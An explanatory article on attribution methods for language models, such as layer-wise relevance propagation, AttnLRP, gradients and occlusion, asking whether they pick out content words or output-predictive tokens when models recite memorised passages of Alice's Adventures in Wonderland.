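# Do attribution methods for language models find content words or the tokens that predict the output?

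## Words, predictions and memory cues in a language model

An attribution method scores each piece of a language model's input for its part in a chosen output. Researchers use such methods to find out why a model produced a particular word and, more recently, to look for the words that trigger a memorised text. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied one to passages of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* that a model could recite. The highest-scoring words included "be", "had", "in" and "could", and only one of the book's characters, Alice. The method may have identified the wrong words, or the model may depend on these words and people may be wrong to expect others.

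*Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* opens with "Alice was beginning to get very tired of sitting by her sister on the", and the next word is "bank". A reader who knows the book could probably supply it from just "Alice", "tired" and "sister", in any order. Someone who has never read it would use "on the", which must be followed by a noun, and "sitting", which suggests something to sit on, and would guess "sofa" or "bench". It is harder to tell which words a language model uses, because a model whose training text contained the book many times could predict "bank" in either way, or by combining the two.

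### Tokens, logits and attention

A language model works on tokens: whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and its successor Llama 3.1 has 128,256. A common word like "the" takes one token, while a rare one may take several. For a given stretch of text the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token:

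$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A forty-token recitation therefore takes forty separate predictions, and the words that help with one may not help with the next.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "bank" exceeds that of "sofa" by 3, "bank" is about twenty times as probable, whatever the two values are. An input word that raises both logits by the same amount doesn't change how probable "bank" is relative to "sofa", though it may make both much more probable relative to a verb.

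Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which information travels between positions in the text through a mechanism called attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head has its own learned weights. At every position a head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, by taking dot products; it scales the results and puts them through a softmax, which yields weights that add up to one; and it returns the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In matrix form, with $d_k$ the length of a key:

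$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In an example with invented numbers, the query at the final "the" in the Alice passage has scaled matches of 2 with "Alice", 1 with "sister" and 0 with "on". If we ignore the other words, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the head passes on mostly the value at "Alice".

Keys and values have different functions. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare keys to a book's index and values to its text. The index shows where a subject is discussed, but only the text explains it. *Attention as Binding* (2025) suggests that keys can encode a role, such as being the subject of a sentence, while values encode whatever fills that role. If so, the property that makes a token easy for the model to find may differ from the information the token contributes once found.

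### Attribution scores and perturbation tests

The simplest attribution method, described in Bau Lab's *Week 7* (course notes from an interpretability group at Northeastern University), requires no theory of the network. It runs the model on the full text and records the probability $p$ of the output, then removes or masks token $i$ and runs the model again to get $p_i$. The token's score is the drop $p - p_i$. If "bank" had a probability of 0.90 and fell to 0.35 without "sister", the score of "sister" would be 0.55. This requires one run per token. Methods that use the network's internals need less computation. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), passes the output score backwards from layer to layer to the input. A perturbation test uses removal to check another method's scores, since deleting high-scoring tokens should change the output more than deleting low-scoring ones.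 Removal leaves gaps in sentences, which may make the model behave unusually, and removing one token at a time undercounts tokens that work together. If "Alice" and "sister" were each enough to produce "bank", removing either one alone would change nothing and both would score zero.

### Grammar and role

Two ways of sorting words are confused in this subject. The first is grammatical, and divides words into content words and function words. Content words are the nouns, names, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs that carry subject matter. Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "in" and "could" (the phrase "function token" also includes punctuation). Sorting words this way takes only a dictionary and a little parsing, and doesn't depend on a language model.

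We can also sort words by what they do in a particular case. An output-predictive token is an input token that changes the probability of the output, whatever the token means. A context-bearing keyword identifies the text or topic, as a character's name does. The Alice passage shows that keywords and output-predictive tokens do not always correspond to content words and function words.

| Word | Grammar | Identifies the book? | Helps to predict "bank"? |
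|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | content word | yes, fairly well | probably, if the model has memorised the book |
| sitting | content word | hardly | probably, since it suggests a place to sit |
| the (the last word) | function word | no | probably, since a noun phrase has begun |
| beginning | content word | no | probably very little |

"Alice" plays both roles, while "beginning" may play neither. The roles also overlap in the word lists Dinh and colleagues made for the book. They made three lists, each by a different procedure, and "alice" is the only word on all of them. Function words can also identify a text when they come in a row. "To be or not to be" contains no name or noun, yet most English readers can say which play it comes from.

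The last column of the table is guesswork. Determining whether a token predicts the output requires a measurement on an actual model, and intuition about which tokens should matter is a poor substitute.

### Memory cues

Whether a word triggers a memory is another question, and psychologists had a theory of it long before language models existed. In 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson set out the encoding specificity principle, usually summarised as the claim that recall succeeds when the cues present at retrieval overlap with those present at encoding, when the person first took the information in. Thomson (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that he designed the early experiments behind it as a graduate student to show that Tulving, his supervisor, was wrong. Participants studied each word beside a weakly related one. Later the weakly related word helped them to recall the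 word they had studied, but a strongly related word that had been absent during study did not. Badham, Poirier and colleagues (2016), in *Aging and Memory as Discrimination*, give an example from this line of work, in which people who had studied "train" with "black" recalled "black" better from "train" than from "white".

The usual summary says more than the original claim did. Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, point out that encoding specificity states a necessary condition: a cue cannot work unless the person encoded the item in relation to it. It does not follow that more overlap brings better recall, because a cue can also match too many other things. They express the point as a choice rule, in which the probability that cue $X$ retrieves event $E_1$ depends on the similarity $s$ between the two, relative to the cue's similarity to every candidate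 in memory:

$$P(E_1 \mid X) = \frac{s(X, E_1)}{\sum_n s(X, E_n)}$$

A cue with a similarity of 0.6 to its target and to each of five competitors retrieves the target one time in six, while a cue with a similarity of 0.3 to the target and 0.05 to each competitor retrieves it more than half the time. In Poirier and colleagues' experiments, people learned targets together with sets of cues, some of which belonged to two targets. Adding one of these shared cues to a cue that already singled out the target could slow people down, even though it restored more of the original setting.

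A memory cue here means an input token, or a group of tokens, on which recall of a particular stored text or fact depends. The function word "the" appears both in the prompt and in the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* that the model trained on, so its overlap is perfect, but it also appears in practically every other English text in the training data. Overlap alone therefore gives no reason to prefer names to function words as cues. The reason has to come from how well a cue distinguishes one text from others, and a group of words can do this even if each word in it is common. Dinh and colleagues also hypothesise that the cues are keywords. This hypothesis is not part of the 1973 principle and needs its own evidence.

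Research on reading connects human memory to transformers. Cue-based retrieval theory holds that a reader who meets a verb uses its features as cues to retrieve the verb's subject from working memory, and that similar candidates interfere. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* with an experiment in which people read "was complaining" more slowly when the sentence contained "warehouse" as a second grammatical subject besides the true one, "resident". Attention works similarly, in that the query resembles the set of cues, the keys resemble the features of the items in memory, and the match between them determines what is retrieved. The softmax also divides one match by the sum of all matches, like the choice rule above.

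The analogy between attention and memory retrieval is loose in places. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, note that if every attention head performs a retrieval, a standard model with 144 heads performs 144 retrievals at each word. They built a model with a single head so that there would be exactly one. A bigger gap is that attention retrieves from the tokens of the current prompt, whereas a memorised book is stored in the weights the model learned in training. Gershman and colleagues partly bridge this gap with a theorem that a linear layer trained by gradient descent is mathematically equivalent to a key-value memory of its training inputs, but the theorem doesn't specify which words of a prompt would serve as the cue.

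Dinh and colleagues tested part of the analogy. They paired factual prompts with prompts of the same length that call for a different answer, and while the model processed one prompt, they replaced its keys, values or both with those from the other. When they swapped only the values, the models gave the other prompt's answer in at least half of the cases (OLMo 2) and up to 90 per cent (Qwen 2.5). When they swapped both, the models always gave the other prompt's answer. Swapping only the keys reduced accuracy to around 30 to 40 per cent but did not make the models give the other prompt's answer. These results fit the view that values hold content and keys act as addresses. However, they support a theory of memory less strongly than they appear to, because the output of attention is by definition a weighted sum of values, so bringing in another prompt's values was always likely to bring in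 its content. The swap also covers every token in the prompt, so it cannot identify any particular word as the cue.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and verbatim memorisation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system would do better at their task, because content words look like better explanations and appear with the correct answers, but the highlights are unrelated to how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. By that standard, the fact that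 "be" and "had" look like poor keywords for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* makes them less plausible as an explanation but isn't evidence that they are unfaithful.

Faithfulness is much harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, such as perturbation tests, that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that can change from one task or model to the next. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be perfectly faithful and call for judging faithfulness by degree.

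Memorised text is useful for studying memory cues because the researcher knows what the model has retrieved. Verbatim memorisation means that a model continues a passage from its training data word for word. The continuation has to be long or unusual enough that general knowledge of English would not produce it, as it would produce "time" after "once upon a". Studies also need a rule for what counts as a match. Dinh and colleagues required a score of 1 on ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the true continuation appears in the model's output in the same order. This rule is slightly looser than a word-for-word match because it allows extra words in between.

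There are three views of what the odd word lists mean. Dinh and colleagues hold that methods such as LRP tend to pick out tokens that predict the output and do not reliably isolate the words that carry the context. A second view is that function words do carry context inside a model, so a high score on "had" or "could" may be correct. A third is that the answer may depend on what the method is asked to explain, because the words that make "bank" likely may differ from those that make it more likely than "sofa".

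## How relevance propagation and other methods score tokens

Whether a high score on "had" or "could" is a mistake depends on what the score measures. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from one number the model computed, usually the logit of the token it produced, and divides it among the input tokens. If "sister" receives a score of 2, LRP attributes 2 units of the logit of "bank" to "sister". LRP divides the logit in many small steps, each with its own rule, and researchers still disagree about the rules for attention.

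### Sharing out one logit

The model has to run first, so that every intermediate number is available. LRP then gives the target, the logit under explanation, a relevance equal to its own value, and gives every other logit a relevance of zero. From there it works backwards. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed, until the relevance reaches the input. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, write the aim as

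$$\mathrm{logit}_w = \sum_t R_t^{l} \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

where $R_t^{l}$ is the relevance of token position $t$ at layer $l$, and $w$ is the target token. The usual name for this property is conservation. If the logit of "bank" is 12, the scores of the input tokens should add up to 12, so each score is a part of a known whole.

Most of a transformer's arithmetic takes place in linear layers, where each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the bias: $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$. LRP handles these layers with the epsilon rule:

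$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

The fraction is the share of output $j$ that came from input $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and the output's relevance is also 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. Negative relevance marks an input that counteracted the output.

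Shares become extreme when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.9 leave an output of 0.1, so a relevance of 1 at that output becomes 50 for the first input and −49 for the second. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which runs LRP through a network one operation at a time, instead splits relevance at additions in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The same two inputs would then get about 0.505 and 0.495. These shares are less extreme, but the input that lowered the output now appears to have raised it.

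An activation function, such as the SiLU in Llama models, takes one number and returns one number. Because there is only one input, the identity rule assigns it all of the output's relevance, $R_i = R_j$, regardless of the function's shape.

Normalisation layers cause more trouble. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the inputs therefore leaves the output practically unchanged, so a method that scores inputs by the effect of scaling them up gives them almost no credit. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that under an ordinary gradient method the relevance below the layer is only $1 - \mathrm{Var}/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var})$ of the relevance above it. With a variance of 1 and the common setting of $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance remains. They instead treat the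 standard deviation as a constant, which makes the layer linear and lets the epsilon rule apply. This is a simplification, since the standard deviation depends on the input, but later versions of LRP have kept it.

Conservation is never quite exact in practice. Some of the relevance goes to the biases, which contribute to outputs but don't belong to any token, and $\varepsilon$ absorbs a little more. Arras and colleagues note that the token scores add up to the logit only if all the biases are zero, so programmers can set the biases to zero to check their code.

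### Two treatments of attention

An attention head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input tokens. LRP therefore needs a rule for dividing credit between a token's value and the weight the head gives it.

Ali and colleagues give all of it to the value. They treat the attention weights as constants, so the head becomes one more linear layer, and relevance flows to token $i$ by

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}} R(y_j)$$

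where $x_i$ is the token's vector, $p_{ij}$ is the weight on token $i$ at position $j$, and $y_j$ is the head's output there. Queries and keys receive nothing. The scores then describe what the head passed on and leave out why it looked where it did. For recall this could be a serious omission, since swapping only the keys reduced accuracy in Dinh and colleagues' experiment.

AttnLRP, from Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, sends relevance along both routes. Applying the epsilon rule separately to the weights and the values would count everything twice, so AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between its factors. The justification comes from Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A product falls to zero if either factor does, so both factors are equally indispensable and each deserves half. For an attention weight $A_{ji}$,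 a value component $V_{ip}$ and an output $O_{jp}$, the rule is

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji} V_{ip} \frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

The half that goes to the weights still has to get through the softmax, which produced them from the attention scores. AttnLRP uses

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R_i' - s_i \sum_j R_j'\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is now the attention score of token $i$ (the scaled match between query and key), $s_i$ is its softmax weight, and $R_i'$ is the relevance arriving at that weight from above. The term $s_i \sum_j R_j'$ is what the token would get if the head divided relevance strictly in proportion to attention weight. A token with a positive attention score gains relevance through the softmax if $R_i'$ is larger than this share and loses relevance if it is smaller. The attention score is a product of query and key, so each receives half of $R_i$.

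Researchers have not settled on one way to treat attention. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists DAVE, a newer method for image models that again holds attention fixed. The two approaches also differ in how they handle the products in Llama 2's feed-forward layers, which sit between attention layers and process each position separately. AttnLRP splits these products in half too, whereas Achtibat and colleagues' adaptation of the constant-attention method holds the non-linear factor fixed.

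### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attention head attends to three earlier tokens, "rabbit", "down" and "the", and its output adds directly to the target logit. The attention scores are ln 5, ln 3 and ln 2, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Per unit of weight, the tokens' values add 1.0, 4.0 and −0.5 to the logit, so the logit is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 1.6.

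| Step | rabbit | down | the | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | 1.61 | 1.10 | 0.69 | |
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Value contribution | 1.00 | 4.00 | −0.50 | |
| **Relevance with constant attention** | **0.50** | **1.20** | **−0.10** | **1.60** |
| AttnLRP: half to the value | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| AttnLRP: half to the weight | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.80 |
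| The weight's half after the softmax | −0.24 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.01 |
| Half of that to the key | −0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| **AttnLRP relevance (value plus key)** | **0.13** | **0.80** | **−0.12** | **0.80** |

When attention weights are treated as constants, each token's relevance is its weight times its value contribution. Under AttnLRP, the relevance of "rabbit" drops from 0.50 to 0.13. "Rabbit" has the largest weight, but its value contribution of 1.0 is below the head's weighted average of 1.6, so attention to it lowers the logit. "Down" gains relevance on the key side because its value contribution is above that average.

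"Down" ranks first under both treatments because it contributes most to the logit. If "rabbit" had the value contribution of 4.0 and "down" had 1.0, "rabbit" would rank first under both. The rules use only scores, weights and contributions, so whether a word identifies *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* matters only if it affects those numbers. It might well affect them in a model that had memorised the book. The method could detect that effect, but it would come from the model, since the rules don't favour names.

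The example also shows where AttnLRP loses part of the total. A relevance of 0.80 enters the softmax and less than 0.01 comes out. The amount that comes out equals half the covariance between attention scores and value contributions under the attention weights. This covariance is large when the tokens that match the query best also contribute most to the logit. In the example the two are almost unrelated, so almost all the relevance entering the softmax is lost. The covariance is also close to zero if a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, and the head then passes on only the half of the relevance that goes to the value. The total doesn't halve at every layer, however, because relevance also flows through the residual connection, which carries each token's vector around the head and adds it back afterwards.

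Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss because part of the softmax's output acts like a bias and belongs to no token. A softmax over $N$ tokens gives each a weight of $1/N$ even when every attention score is zero. In their example, Llama 2 was given a passage about Mount Everest and had to continue "the 1922 expedition reached 8," with a 3. Two earlier treatments of the softmax that keep total relevance constant produced relevances of up to about $10^{15}$ in size, because they can assign relevance to an attention score of zero, and the next step then divides by that score. Relevances from AttnLRP and constant attention stayed between −4 and 4. AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct token in the passage, while constant attention concentrated on the marker that opens the sequence. This is a single example, and comparing scores with a reader's idea of the right token tests plausibility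 more than faithfulness.

AttnLRP's relevances can change even when the model's predictions don't. If we add 1 to all three attention scores, the softmax weights and the logit stay the same, but the relevances change to about 0.05, 0.98 and −0.23. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) similarly criticises the product rule for violating implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function should get the same scores. For example, if a network multiplies three factors in one step, each gets a third of the relevance, but if it multiplies two of them first, those two get a quarter each and the other gets half. The same paper finds that skipping the softmax agrees better with the effect of removing tokens, whereas Achtibat and colleagues' own deletion tests favour AttnLRP.

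### LRP as a modified gradient

Early LRP software replaced the backward step of every layer with a special rule. There is an easier way, which starts from the gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each input changes. Gradient×Input multiplies each input by its gradient:

$$R(x_i) = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear layer, multiplying the gradient by the input already gives the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. The gradient at input $i$ is the sum of the gradients at the outputs, each multiplied by its weight $w_{ij}$. Multiplying this sum by $z_i$ and writing each output's gradient as $R_j/z_j$ gives the LRP formula. Only the non-linear layers need separate treatment.

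Arras and colleagues alter those layers so that they return the same values as before but have different gradients. PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, has a function called detach() that makes a number count as a constant when the software computes gradients. The changes are short:

- For an activation function $g$, replace $g(z)$ with $z \cdot [g(z)/z]_{\text{detach}}$, which produces the identity rule.
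- For a normalisation layer, detach the standard deviation.
- For LRP with constant attention, detach the attention weights.
- For AttnLRP, replace each product $z_a z_b$ with $\tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b + [\tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b]_{\text{detach}}$.

In the last case, the two halves still add up to $z_a z_b$, but only one of them has a gradient. The gradient at $z_a$ is half its usual size, so multiplying it by $z_a$ gives half the product's relevance, as AttnLRP requires. The softmax needs no change because AttnLRP's softmax rule gives the same result as plain Gradient×Input for that layer.

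Arras and colleagues released this as a toolbox, LRPx. It computed AttnLRP 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original software, LXT, on a small BERT model, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B. LXT's developers have since adopted the technique and recommend it to most users. In LXT, a user patches the model's code, runs the text through the model, picks a logit and uses PyTorch to compute the gradient. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding, so the software multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results to get one relevance for the token. The user can pick any logit, including one for a token the model rated as unlikely.

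### The same example under other methods

The table gives the other common methods' scores for the three-token example. The occlusion scores assume that the remaining weights rescale to sum to one after a token is removed, and the Integrated Gradients calculation starts from embeddings of zero. The table omits any small amount that a method also assigns to the current position for its query.

| Method | rabbit | down | the | Cost |
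|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention | 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.10 | one forward and one backward pass |
| AttnLRP | 0.13 | 0.80 | −0.12 | one forward and one backward pass |
| ALTI-Logit | 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.10 | two forward passes |
| Raw attention | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | one forward pass |
| Gradient×Input | 0.02 | 1.99 | −0.39 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 1.58 | −0.26 | one forward and one backward pass per step, often 20 steps |
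| Occlusion | −0.60 | 1.03 | −0.53 | one forward pass per token, plus one |

None of the formulas behind this table includes a term for a word's part of speech, meaning or rarity, but some of the methods can still favour one kind of word indirectly. Tokenization can have this effect on all the token-level scores. If an unusual name is split into three tokens, its relevance may be divided among them, and each may rank below a common word that is a single token. Summing the tokens' scores corrects for this if a method's scores are additive, as in LRP.

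**ALTI-Logit** comes from Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. It relies on the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and that the logit is a linear function of the final total. Leaving out biases, the logit is therefore a sum:

$$\mathrm{logit}_w = x_t^0 U_w + \sum_l o_t^l U_w + \sum_l \sum_j T_{t,j}^l(x_j^{l-1})\, U_w$$

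In this formula, $U_w$ is the output vector of the target token, $x_t^0$ is the embedding at the current position, $o_t^l$ is the output of feed-forward layer $l$, and $T_{t,j}^l$ is the vector attention adds from position $j$, with the attention weights treated as constants. By the middle layers, the vector at each position mixes information from several tokens, so ALTI-Logit also estimates each token's share. Ferrando and colleagues give an example with the target "time". Two positions contribute 10 and 4 logits, and "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so "upon" receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

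A high score means that attention carried a token's information to the current position, where it raised the logit. A function word such as "upon" can do this just as a noun can. ALTI-Logit matches constant attention in the table because the example has only one head and no feed-forward layers. In a full model, it doesn't trace the feed-forward contributions back to any token. Achtibat and colleagues cite research that located factual knowledge in feed-forward layers, so much of the recall of memorised text could happen in the part ALTI-Logit doesn't trace.

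**Raw attention** uses the weights themselves as scores. It is the only method in the table that puts "rabbit" first, because it ignores the values. A high weight means that a token's key matched the query well, which is evidence about where the head looked and says little about what it found. The weights are also the same whether one asks about "bank" or "sofa". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews a further problem, that quite different attention weights can lead to nearly identical predictions, so the output doesn't single out one set of weights as the explanation. Attention rollout extends the idea to a model with $L$ layers by multiplying their attention matrices together:

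$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connections. Rollout accounts for the mixing of tokens between layers, but the result still doesn't depend on the target.

**Gradient×Input** in its plain form measures how fast the logit would rise if a token's embedding grew slightly. This is the sensitivity at one point, and the logit may respond quite differently to a large change, such as removing the word. The scores also add up to the wrong total. In the example, the three tokens and the query together get 1.63 instead of 1.6, and the excess is twice the covariance from the softmax calculation. Ali and colleagues identified this covariance as the reason gradient explanations overstate or understate the contribution of some attention heads. In deep networks, the gradient is also noisy. Some researchers use only the size of the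 gradient, $\lVert \partial f / \partial x_i \rVert$, without multiplying by the input. This size is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that supports the output from one that opposes it.

**Integrated Gradients** reduces the dependence on one point. It moves from a baseline input $x'$ to the real input $x$ in small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

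The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline. In the example, this difference is 1.6, including the query's share of about 0.03. A token with a high score accounts for much of the rise from the baseline. The baseline is hard to choose. An embedding of zeros corresponds to no word, and the points between it and a real sentence correspond to no text that the model saw in training. Arras and colleagues left the method out of their comparison partly because a researcher can't tune the baseline without knowing the right answer.

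**Occlusion** is the removal method from the course notes, here with logits instead of probabilities. If $m_w(x)$ is the logit of $w$ for the full input and $m_w(x_{\neg s})$ is the logit without token $s$, the score is

$$m_w(x) - m_w(x_{\neg s})$$

Occlusion has to be repeated for each word of the recitation, but a high score has a concrete meaning: the logit falls when the word is removed. In the example, removing "rabbit" makes the head move most of the freed attention to "down", and the logit rises from 1.6 to 2.2, so "rabbit" scores −0.60. LRP with constant attention gives it 0.50. Both scores are correct, since LRP measures how much "rabbit" supplied to the logit and occlusion measures how the logit changes without it. In real text, occlusion may also favour function words for a reason unrelated to memory, because deleting "the" can make a sentence ungrammatical, and the effect of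 the bad grammar on the model's prediction becomes part of the score.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the gap in the sentence. Instead of deleting a token, they average over every token that could have stood in its place, in proportion to how probable each is given the rest of the prompt. For a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

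$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with position } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

This score does favour some words, though its formula doesn't refer to them either. The average in the denominator includes the actual token. If the rest of the prompt gives that token a probability of $b$, the denominator is at least $b$ times the numerator, so the score cannot exceed $\log(1/b)$. A "the" that the context makes 95 per cent certain can score at most 0.05, while a name with a probability of 1 per cent can score up to 4.6. In ordinary text this should favour content words, which are harder to predict. If the model has memorised a book, however, "Alice" may be as predictable from the surrounding words as "the", and the limit on the name's score would then be just as low.

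## The view that attribution finds predictive tokens and misses content words

Dinh and colleagues think LRP is a poor way to find memory cues because it explains the prediction of the next token, and much of what determines that token has nothing to do with the book the model is reciting. In the *Alice* passage, the words "on the" help predict that a noun comes next, so LRP correctly gives them credit. A list of the highest-scoring words will therefore include many grammatical words.

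They have stronger evidence for this than the list's odd appearance. LXT, the software for AttnLRP, gave the last token of a passage the highest relevance so regularly that they had to leave that token out. They cut the passages at fixed intervals, so the last token could be any word, and its high score must come from its position next to the word the model is about to produce. When they interfered with LXT's high-scoring words inside the model, it lost the memorised text, but its output also became repetitive and less like human prose. Interfering with names and other distinctive words reduced recall with less damage to the prose. A cue for one book should matter much more for reciting that book than for writing English in general, so the distinctive words look like cues, while LXT's words look like part of what the model needs to produce any sentence.

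### Passages, keywords and heads

Dinh and colleagues cut out-of-copyright novels from Project Gutenberg into passages of 512 tokens, each starting 30 tokens after the one before. They gave each passage to seven models and compared each model's output with the next 40 tokens of the book. For each model, they kept only the passages it continued with a ROUGE-L recall of 1, so each model had its own set. Neighbouring passages share 482 of their 512 tokens, so the sets are less informative than the same number of non-overlapping passages would be.

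For each book they compared three lists of 20 keywords:

- They asked GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, for 20 names or expressions "idiosyncratic to the text", preferably of one or two words.
- They collected the tokens with the highest relevance in each passage according to LXT and combined the scores over all passages.
- They looked for the attention heads, and the single key dimensions within heads, that had the largest values for GPT-4o's keywords. They then scored the words of the passages by their key values and took the top 20. (This is their own proposal, called the key-projection method here.)

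To test a list, they found every occurrence of its words in a passage and set the keys at those positions to zero in a few selected heads, leaving the values unchanged. As a control, they zeroed the keys of an equal number of random words in each passage that were not on the list. This is a finer test than their earlier swaps of keys and values, which affected every token at once.

They wanted the number of heads to be in proportion to the size of the model. The share of heads still varied a lot:

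| Model | Passages from *Alice* | Heads selected | Key heads per layer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 78 | 2 | 32 | 6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 278 | 3 | 40 | 8% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 38 | 4 | 64 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 811 | 1 | 8 | 13% |
| Phi-4 | 50 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 120 | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 296 | all | 40 | 100% |

In Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5, several query heads share each key head, so zeroing one key head affects several query heads.

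### Three lists for one book

The table sorts the three lists for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* by type of word. LXT's list and the key-projection list come from Llama 2 7B.

| List | Characters | Other content words | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Alice, Cheshire, Dinah, Duchess, Mock Turtle, Queen, sister, White Rabbit | Australia, bank, caucus-race, daisies, latitude, lobster quadrille, longitude, New Zealand, orange marmalade, rabbit-hole, schoolroom, waistcoat-pocket | none |
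| LXT | Alice | atom, barrowful, moment, said, thought, time | an, as, be, by, could, down, had, her, in, might, she, this, what |
| Key projection | Alice, caterpillar, Dinah, dormouse, rabbit | aloud, angrily, fountains, frightened, hastily, hurry, lefthand, melancholy, mushroom, nursing, queer, sleepy, sneezing, timidly, whiskers | none |

Thirteen of LXT's 20 words are function words, if we count "be", "had" and "down", which also have other uses. LXT's list shares only "Alice" with GPT-4o's, while the key-projection list shares "Alice" and "Dinah", the name of Alice's cat. Dinh and colleagues consider the key-projection list comparable in meaning to GPT-4o's, and anyone who knows the book would recognise it from the words "dormouse", "caterpillar" and "mushroom".

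However, content words are not always context-bearing keywords. "Angrily", "hastily", "frightened" and "melancholy", for example, would fit *Frankenstein* or *Wuthering Heights* just as well.

A different weakness of GPT-4o's list is that most of its entries occur in the first few pages of the book, and some, such as "orange marmalade" and "New Zealand", occur nowhere else. GPT-4o was told in the prompt that it would get "a long passage of text", and it seems to have drawn mostly on the beginning. A passage from the trial scene at the end contains few of the listed words, and the model can't be relying on the missing ones to recite that scene.

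LXT's two rare words, "barrowful" and "atom", each occur twice in quick succession in the book. Someone says that a barrowful will do to begin with, and Alice wonders what it will be a barrowful of. Later, Alice says she doesn't believe there is an atom of meaning in a set of verses, and the jury writes her remark down. If a passage ended between the two mentions of a word, the model could predict the second by copying the first, and the first would rightly get a high relevance. Two words don't prove much, but they fit Dinh and colleagues' description of LXT's words as predictive of the output. They also show that predictive words don't have to be common or grammatical.

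### Adding scores over many passages

LRP gives one score to each token in one passage. To get a list for a whole book, Dinh and colleagues had to combine scores from dozens or hundreds of passages. For a word $t$ they used

$$S(t) = \sum_{x} \frac{1}{N_x(t)} \sum_{j=1}^{N_x(t)} \mathrm{score}_{x,j}(t)$$

where $x$ is a passage, $N_x(t)$ is the number of times the word occurs in it, and $\mathrm{score}_{x,j}(t)$ is the score of its $j$-th occurrence. The formula takes an average within each passage and then a sum over all passages, so a word gains by turning up in many of them.

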